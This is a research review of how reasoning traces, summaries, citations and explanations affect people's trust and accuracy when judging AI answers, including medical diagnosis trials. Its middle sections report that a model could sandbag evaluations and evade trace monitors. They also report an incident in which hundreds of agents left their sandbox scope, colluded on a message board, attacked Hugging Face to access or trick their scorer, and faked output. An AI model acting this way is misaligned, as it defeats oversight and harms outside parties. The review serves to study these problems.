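This explains why several additions persuaded people without giving them good reasons. Sun and colleagues added expressions of certainty to both correct and flawed reasoning. Palod and colleagues' post-hoc explanations came from a model instructed to defend every answer. Readers could learn something from these explanations only by judging how good the defence was, and a capable model can often defend a wrong answer well.

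The same is true of arguments against an answer if a model produces them for every answer. In one example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes it might have made, such as getting the sign of an intermediate result wrong. A reader could check that step and see that the objection did not apply. If the answer had been wrong, one of the objections might have identified the actual mistake. Two-sided arguments can therefore help readers decide which steps to check, but only if the readers are able to check them.

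Zhu and colleagues added such information directly. For mathematics, they had a model compare a response with other attempts at the same problem and rewrite the justification to point out any disagreement. For example, if the first attempt multiplies two quantities and most of the others add them, the new justification can include a warning about that step. Adding this information raised verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three small models they tested on two sets of problems. Rewriting the justifications to be simpler, more formal or more structured, without adding information, did not consistently help, and it lowered verifiability on the school arithmetic problems in every case.

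Comparing attempts did not reliably help with factual questions. For these questions, Zhu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each claim in a justification and mark the doubtful ones. This raised verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09, but the readers benefited from the stronger model's knowledge, and someone with access to that model could have asked it the original question. The method would make more sense where individual claims can be checked easily and reliably but the whole answer cannot, as with a legal argument whose cited cases can be looked up.

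Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the justifications a model was least confident in to sound unsure. This seldom worked better than making all the justifications or none sound unsure, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had found that matching wording to confidence helped people. The results may differ because the readers in Zhu and colleagues' study were language models that could partly check the reasoning themselves, or because its confidence scores were less informative.

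Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking people for a tentative answer before showing them the model's reasoning, so that any disagreement gives them a reason to check. They did not test this directly. Participants in the full-trace group saw the answer after a delay, so they could form their own view first, but only about a fifth described doing so. An interface that waited for the user's answer might get more people to do this, though those who wanted a quick reply could type anything to move on.

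## What users report and what developers show them

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and knew which answers were wrong. Chatbot users have to decide which answers to check, and they see only as much of the model's reasoning as its developer displays. Users have reported in surveys and interviews how well they think they handle this, and developers have explained what they display and why.

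### How well people think they can judge answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults who used a system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot at least once a month. All of them had signed up to take surveys for the polling company YouGov. They rated how confident they were that they could evaluate the accuracy of chatbots' responses, and said how often in the past 30 days they had received false or inaccurate responses.

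| Confidence in evaluating accuracy | Share | False or inaccurate responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 13.8% | Very often | 6% |
| Quite confident | 30.9% | Quite often | 13% |
| Moderately confident | 34.5% | Sometimes | 34% |
| Somewhat confident | 16.2% | Rarely | 27% |
| Not at all confident | 4.6% | Never | 19% |

Warren and colleagues report that 95.4% of respondents were at least somewhat confident and that 81% had come across inaccurate information. Each figure combines four of the five answer options, so the first includes people with little confidence and the second includes people who rarely saw an error. Fewer than half were quite or extremely confident, and about a fifth saw errors quite often or very often.

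People can only report the errors they noticed. Someone who believed every wrong answer would honestly say she had never received one and would have no reason to doubt her judgement. To find out whether people's confidence was justified, the researchers would have had to test the same people on answers known to be right or wrong.

Reports of checking have a similar weakness. Almost everyone (94.7%) said they verified responses some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They most often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. People may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible, and they may check answers that look suspicious but miss plausible mistakes. The survey listed seven ways of verifying a response, but reading the model's reasoning was not one of them, so it did not measure how many people use traces this way.

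The sample may also differ from typical AI users. YouGov matched it to American adults by age, gender, race and education, but people who use AI every month are probably younger on average.

An experiment that Warren and colleagues ran in June 2025 with 5,151 AI users from the same panel gives some idea of how well such people judge answers. Each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a wrong answer, which recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5, giving right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

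Most participants also saw a sign that the chatbot had high or low confidence in its answer. The researchers attached both kinds of sign to right and wrong answers alike, so the signs did not indicate whether an answer was right. They still affected these participants' ratings about as much as correctness did. The average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence, and it was also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones.

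The participants had not asked these questions themselves and had little reason to look anything up, so they might do better with a question that mattered to them. The experiment also did not measure how confident they were in their own ability. But it shows that regular users can miss quite basic errors, which is a reason to doubt the confidence users reported in the survey.

In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took "85%" to be the probability that the answer was right, and others the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

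### What people believe a chatbot is doing

People's beliefs about how a chatbot works also affect what they check. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 people at a British university. They thought aloud while using Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most were young women who had used other chatbots, so the study can show kinds of belief but not how common they are among users in general.

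Participants mostly thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. Seymour and colleagues note that this is surprisingly close to the truth, because Copilot bases its answers on a web search. Participants may have got the idea from the messages Copilot displayed while they waited, such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". In Dennett's terms, they were taking the design stance, using what they knew about a more familiar product. Some also wrote to Copilot as they would to a person.

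The comparison with a search engine was less helpful for predicting answers. Language models often give different answers to the same question, but participants commonly believed that Copilot would repeat its answer later as long as its sources had not changed. When Copilot gave a poor answer, many participants blamed their own wording, which may lead people to rewrite the question when they should be doubting the model.

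Participants knew that chatbots make things up, and many said they would check anything with real consequences. In practice, they often treated a citation as enough. One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and it cited a page on how to talk to people in distress, from a training course called SAGE & THYME. She at first considered the site trustworthy because of its web address, and noticed the mistake only after the interviewer asked what the page was about.

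Seymour and colleagues argue that citations cannot be relied on to expose a model's errors, because a model can make the same kinds of mistakes in its citations as in its answers. This is too pessimistic about citations that people open, since the page on distress was obviously irrelevant once the participant looked at it. A citation gives the user something outside the model to check, while a trace is more text from the model. But neither a citation nor a trace helps a user who is reassured by seeing it and doesn't read it. None of the participants asked Copilot how it had produced an answer.

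### From hidden reasoning to summaries

Developers decide how much of a model's reasoning users can see, and their reasons have often had little to do with helping users judge answers. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw traces and showed summaries written by a model. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the company said it might want to monitor traces for misbehaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model was free to write anything in its trace, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow company policy or to please users. The company also did not want users to see what such a trace might contain. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

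In January 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and read its traces in full. Its documentation told programmers that they could view and display the traces and distil them, which means training another model on them. A company concerned about competitive advantage would want to prevent distillation. The traces users saw were complete, but DeepSeek had trained R1 to make them sound conversational, which is the kind of shaping OpenAI had wanted to avoid.

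Anthropic made raw traces visible in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, calling the display a research preview. In *Claude's extended thinking*, it said that seeing the reasoning would help people understand and check answers, and help researchers look for contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answers. The company had not given the trace its usual character training, and warned that users might find it impersonal and that it might contain wrong or half-formed ideas. It also warned that the trace might not show what determined the answer, and that people could study traces to find ways around the model's safety measures.

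Three months later, with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic began to summarise longer traces. By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered summaries at most. OpenAI advised programmers not to show their users raw traces even from the downloadable gpt-oss, because the traces may contain harmful content or repeat private instructions.

These decisions reflect a conflict between users, who want traces that are short, clear and polite, and people monitoring a model, who want traces that nobody has tidied up. If training rewards traces that look honest, the model will learn to write them whether or not it behaves honestly. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. This means keeping traces from the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning,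 so that the reward depends on its answers and actions. Doing so removes one reason for a model to write misleading traces, but it does not make the traces faithful. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answer to score well could still affect the trace.

A summary lets a developer leave the trace unchanged and still show users something readable. But users can't compare the summary with the original to see what it left out. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, summaries increased trust in the AI without improving people's scores.

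### Traces that reveal less

Keeping the raw trace for monitoring is useful only if a monitor can learn something from it. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect misbehaviour from a trace. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo reported that the more detailed document accompanying the release described the drop as a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models.

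OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When the researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. They found no evidence that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which they took to mean that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits METR's earlier argument that a trace is most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

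OpenAI says these findings come mostly from tests where researchers had told the model to evade monitoring. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading traces, the count could also fall because the traces reveal less. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour without relying on its trace.

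Some critics worried more about future models than about Astra, which uses a looped transformer. This design passes text through some of the same calculations repeatedly, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own traces harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that described monitoring traces as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

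The decrease matters less directly to someone using Astra to answer a question. The tests measured how well a monitor with the full trace could detect deliberate misbehaviour, whereas a user sees a summary and usually wants to know if the answer is right. But the results show that a new model's traces can reveal less than its predecessor's, so evidence about how informative traces are has to be gathered again for each model.

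### Reading traces after an incident

Investigators sometimes read raw traces to find out why a model did something harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks on their own. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other began communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days studying around 1,300 records of the agents' actions, including the raw traces.

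One question was why the agents had attacked the company. They might have wanted to steal solutions to their test, or to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators had other AI agents read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and label every reason that appeared in their traces.

| Reason in the trace | Agents out of 100 |
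|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent received between three and four labels, so the counts alone don't identify a main motive. When the investigators had an AI agent choose a main motive for each record, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60 of the 100 records and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might have wanted the records of earlier attempts because they could contain clues about the scorer. METR concludes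 only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer.

The agents' situation supports this conclusion independently of their traces. Many knew their task was impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. They had also worked out how to generate the expected answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Before the attack, they had spent days on joint projects to get around this supposed check. The stated reasons fit what the agents had been doing, which makes them more credible than a reason found only in a trace.

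METR still had reason to be cautious, because many of the records ran to millions of tokens and it relied on AI agents to find the important passages. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that some of its agents had given a misleading account. At least 7% of the records contained output that agents in the incident had faked, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. Those agents did not seem inclined to alter their traces. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on traces, so the agents had not learned to guard against a scorer reading them.

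Outsiders can check even less. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages from raw traces, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, citing intellectual property. The published report paraphrases some of the others and marks where the investigators were unsure what the agent had meant.

A correct explanation of the attack would not have been enough to predict it. Someone who knows the outcome can search a trace for the reasons that led to it, but someone predicting the outcome has to judge which reasons will prevail. Many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did, though a reader might reasonably have expected those agents to stop. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over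 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, so someone who ignored the traces and predicted that all of them would join would rarely have been wrong.

When scruples did affect an agent's behaviour, they could do so unexpectedly. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for their consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. Both were using a computer they had no right to use. An observer would have been wrong to assume that an agent that objected to sending a misleading email would also object to breaking into a company, as a person probably would.

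The participation rate of over 90% is also a poor guide to other situations. These agents often had impossible tasks and could see hundreds of others cheating, and one OpenAI researcher said they had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some cases. Finding out which of these conditions mattered would require rerunning the agents with solvable tasks or without the message board. METR could not do this with the model used for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that investigations of such incidents cover both questions, and that it acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, titled her own post on the blog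 Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

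## Trials with doctors who see a model's reasoning

In the earlier experiments, most people judged answers from the model's text alone, and reasoning often raised their trust more than their accuracy. A radiologist can also check the model's description against the scan. Several trials have tested how doctors use a model's advice, but only some varied the explanation.

### An experiment with 101 radiologists

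In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to four groups. One group worked without a model. The others saw advice that GPT-4 had generated from the same text and images, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (the five most likely conditions, with a short reason for each), or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

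| Advice | Radiologists | Average length (words) | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 63 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 209 | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 189 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

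Doctors who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no advice (the paper's abstract gives this as 12.2%, but the results section makes the unit clear). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than doctors who saw only the model's diagnosis (P = 0.040). The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true difference could be negligible or twice as large as measured. The model alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of doctors.

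The step-by-step explanations differ from the traces that reasoning models produce. GPT-4 is an older type of model, and the researchers told it to diagnose the patient and explain step by step. In the printed example, about a woman with a painful blind eye and masses in her liver, the explanation names metastatic ocular melanoma in its first sentence and then lists the evidence, which makes it more like a post-hoc explanation. The "diagnosis only" advice for the same patient also contains a brief justification, so the experiment partly compares a long justification with a short one.

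### Whether better advice explains the gain

Each format came from a different prompt, which changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it explained step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice roughly nine times in ten, so one more correct diagnosis in 20 could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points (0.9/20), more than half of the 7.2-point advantage. This effect would be smaller if many radiologists could have diagnosed that patient correctly despite wrong advice.

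Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. They first adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step explanations than with the diagnosis only (P = 0.016), and their odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.66 times as high. At that ratio, a radiologist who would be right 70% of the time with the diagnosis only would be right about 79% of the time with a step-by-step explanation.

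The second check included only the patients for whom the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Doctors' accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with the diagnosis only, 94.0% with step-by-step explanations and 95.8% with differential diagnoses. The advantage of step-by-step explanations over the diagnosis only shrank to 4.4 points and was no longer significant. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight patients.

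The researchers reply that the second check leaves out the patients for whom advice made the most difference. This is a fair point, and there was also little room for improvement above 90%. But the excluded patients include all those for whom one format gave better advice than another, so the check can't rule out that better advice produced much of the gain. The first check suggests that the explanations had a real effect, but it depends on a statistical adjustment across only 20 patients.

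Another analysis adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took. The gain from step-by-step explanations fell to 4.6 points over no advice and 2.5 points over advice that gave only a diagnosis. These adjusted gains are hard to interpret because step-by-step explanations are longer by nature. A better test would give every group the same diagnoses and vary only the explanations.

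### Which advice the radiologists followed

Spitzer and colleagues believe step-by-step explanations worked by helping radiologists recognise the model's errors. In LMU University Hospital's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), Boj Friedrich Hoppe, one of the study's leaders, says what matters is whether physicians can follow the reasoning and critically evaluate the recommendation. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model (for differential diagnoses, the first on the list).

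| Advice | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses far more often when they saw step-by-step explanations than when they saw differential diagnoses, but no more often than when they saw only a diagnosis. The main difference from seeing only a diagnosis was that they accepted more right diagnoses, particularly those with a wrong explanation. They accepted 94.0% of right diagnoses with a wrong explanation and 90.8% of those with a right one. If they had been checking each step, a wrong explanation should have made them more hesitant.

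The step-by-step explanations seem to have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, without noticeably increasing how often they accepted wrong ones. However, the model made only four mistakes with step-by-step explanations and five when it gave only a diagnosis, so the figures for wrong advice may depend on those particular mistakes.

The poor result for differential diagnoses is surprising, because doctors routinely consider alternatives and the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment seemed to help lay readers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions gives the impression that no others are possible. In their example, the reasons given for the other four conditions also mostly explain why each is less likely than the first, so the list still favors one diagnosis.

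### The same advice with and without reasoning

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, came closer to separating the effect of the reasoning from that of the diagnosis. Twenty-eight doctors at a Chinese hospital each diagnosed five patients from their admission records. They answered first without help, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's list of the ten most likely diagnoses, and again after seeing its reasoning and analysis. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's traces, so the doctors probably read a trace summary together with a post-hoc explanation.

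The list of diagnoses improved the doctors' scores significantly (P = 0.006), but the reasoning brought no further significant gain. Only doctors who did not specialise in blood diseases clearly improved. The specialists had scored well from the start.

This is evidence against a large benefit from reasoning once a doctor has seen the diagnoses, but a study of 140 cases could have missed a small one. The doctors also saw the reasoning only after answering twice, and people may be reluctant to change their minds again. Reasoning shown before a doctor forms an opinion might have more influence, which could make the doctor's answers better or worse.

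When the list did not contain the right diagnosis, doctors rarely improved, and seeing the reasoning did not change this. Yu and colleagues conclude that such advice can mislead doctors, but their analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, so it mainly shows that a list without the right diagnosis does not help doctors find it. The size of the effect is also very uncertain (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868).

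### Persuasive reasons for wrong diagnoses

Researchers were studying explanations in medical imaging before language models could write them. In a 2022 trial, 220 American physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a box around the part of the image that supported the diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with comparison images, a difference that could be due to chance. Boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether or not it was right.

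In August 2026, Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published a study in the journal *Radiology* of how the quality of a language model's arguments for its diagnosis affects doctors. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes how ten readers evaluated 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a more accurate or a less accurate model. GPT-5, working from radiologists' descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, working from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. Because the models also differed, we can't tell from this gap how much the descriptions helped.

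Better rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). If readers had a 40% chance of making either mistake, better rationales would reduce mistaken rejections to about 35% and increase mistaken acceptances to about 53%. Whether this helps overall again depends on how often the model is right. Over 100 cases, the two changes would nearly cancel out with GPT-5, but with GPT-4o readers would accept about ten more wrong suggestions and reject only one or two fewer right ones.

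In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, and its rationale described where the mass was and how it looked on the CT scan. The rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis, but the woman actually had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. In another case, three of five readers were wrong at first, but all five chose the right diagnosis after reading an excellent rationale for it.

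The researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random, so the rationales may not have caused all of the difference. A wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings tends to have a better rationale than an absurd diagnosis does, and readers might have found it more plausible even without a rationale.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from a system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

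The table covers the questions on which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA usually switched to its answer, even when it was wrong. Switching was a reasonable policy, since CORA was right in 121 of these 144 disagreements. When they found no support, they were much better at resisting wrong answers, but they also rejected most of the right ones. The physicians judged the citations themselves, and those already inclined to agree with CORA may have read them more generously, so their agreement may partly explain the support they found.

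### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure the harm from wrong advice more easily when they choose which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

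Training in how to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only for the three patients whose recommendations contained them, the drop for those patients was about 28 points.

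About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop may have been larger among those who did. But the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the difference may come from the help that group got. The trial can't show whether doctors given wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating supplied by three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher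 than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light gave the physicians information about whether a particular recommendation was right, which a confident tone does not. It may work less well outside the trial, because other models can probably recognise an error that a researcher has inserted but may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Why expertise may help

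Experts are harder to mislead than novices, partly because they are more likely to know the answer already. In the Seoul study, greater expertise reduced the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half (odds ratio 0.54). *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin diseases, in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it.

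For the same reason, experts often have less to gain from correct advice. The blood specialists in Yu and colleagues' trial did not improve significantly. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which annotated advice on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists. Radiologists became more confident, but their small gain in accuracy could have been due to chance.

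An explanation can also be more informative to an expert because she can check it. Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, and the finding it mentions is really on the scan for 95% of its correct diagnoses but only 60% of its wrong ones. If the model mentions a shadow on the left lung and a radiologist finds no shadow there, she should lower her estimate that the diagnosis is right from 80% to about 33%. If she sees the shadow, she should raise it to about 86%. A patient who can't read the scan can't check the explanation, so his estimate should stay at 80%.

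This kind of checking finds errors only where the model describes something that isn't there. A model can also describe a scan correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. To reject such a diagnosis, a doctor has to know which other diseases look the same, and an explanation about one disease may not remind her of the others. In the chest-wall case, the rationale did not give four of the five readers enough reason to look for another diagnosis.

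Spitzer and colleagues' experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from doctors checking the reasoning. All the participants were radiologists, so there was no lay group for comparison, and wrong explanations did not make the radiologists more cautious about right diagnoses. Step-by-step explanations helped specialists with patients in their own field by about 13 points over no advice, but this gain could also have come from the explanations simply persuading them to accept good advice.

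A doctor who confirms every step of a model's explanation knows that it supports the diagnosis, but not whether the model reached the diagnosis that way. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares a model to a medical student who has memorised that confused elderly patients usually have delirium. The student may do well in examinations but will fail when the right answer depends on a subtle sign in a heart tracing. The paper also found that models' explanations for right answers were often less faithful than those for wrong ones. A sound explanation therefore doesn't show that the model will handle the next patient in the same way.

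### What the trials did not test

Doctors in these trials had more time than many have at work. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and the Pakistani doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. Checking a long explanation against a scan takes time, so a busy radiologist might read only the diagnosis, or accept an explanation because it looks thorough.

The cases were also mostly written descriptions that already contained all the relevant information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of such help have used fixed cases or structured tasks rather than live consultations. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and an early suggestion from a model could influence both. She may have collected only the evidence that the model's suggestion led her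 to look for by the time she reads the explanation.

None of these trials followed doctors over months of use. A doctor might learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes, or might stop checking after a long run of right answers. The trials with planted errors can't show which is more likely, because half the recommendations were wrong. A doctor using a model that is wrong once in 50 cases would have far fewer chances to learn what its errors look like.

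The trials also did not measure what happened to patients. Spitzer and colleagues scored each diagnosis as right or wrong and did not assess the harm a wrong one could cause. Missing a treatable cancer would lower accuracy by the same amount as confusing two diseases that have the same treatment. A format could therefore raise average accuracy and still hurt patients if the errors it introduced were more dangerous than those it prevented.

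## What trust in a high-stakes decision can rest on

Whether there is good reason to trust a model depends partly on who is relying on it and for what. Trials with doctors score each diagnosis as right or wrong, and a hospital can use those scores to decide how far to rely on a model. Someone affected by a decision about a loan, bail or a job may want to challenge it, but an average score gives them no grounds to do so.

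### Warranted trust

People can trust a reliable model for reasons unrelated to its reliability. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) define trust as believing that a model can keep to some agreement, which they call a contract, and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract might be that the model's credit scores are correct, or that they do not depend on race. Trust in this sense requires a risk. A loan officer who relies on the scores risks lending to people who default, and an applicant risks losing a loan she deserves.

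Trust is warranted if the model's reliability causes it, which means the trust would fall if someone made the model worse at keeping the contract. Suppose a loan officer trusts a model because its screens look professional. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so he may be right to rely on it. But his trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model's predictions got worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

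Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust in a model, changing the model's quality, and measuring their trust again. To apply the test to reasoning traces, a bank could secretly replace the model its loan officers use with a worse one that writes equally fluent traces. If the officers trusted the new model just as much, their trust probably came from something other than its accuracy. The test would have to last long enough for them to notice the difference, which could take months if the only sign of a bad decision is a default. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, summaries increased people's trust in a model without improving their scores. This suggests some of the added trust was unwarranted, but the researchers did not test this by varying the model's quality.

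Warranted trust can come from a model's reasoning or from its record. Jacovi and colleagues compare these to trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies or because she has a long history of correct diagnoses. Trust based on reasoning requires the user to understand how the model actually reached its decision and to know what good reasoning about the subject looks like. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can't gain this kind of trust even from a simple diagram of a diagnostic procedure. A reasoning trace appears to offer it, but may leave out part of how the model reached its decision.

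Levy and colleagues, citing Lee and See (2004) among others, say that trust depends on being able to predict what a system will do. Jacovi and colleagues see prediction as the purpose of trust but not a sign of it, because people often trust systems they can't predict.

### What an official, an applicant and an institution need

A loan officer who reviews a model's recommendations has to find the wrong ones. Knowing where the model fails helps him do this, but knowing its overall accuracy doesn't. Suppose a model is right only half the time overall, but is nearly always right about employees and usually wrong about the self-employed. An officer who knows this can still rely on it for employees.

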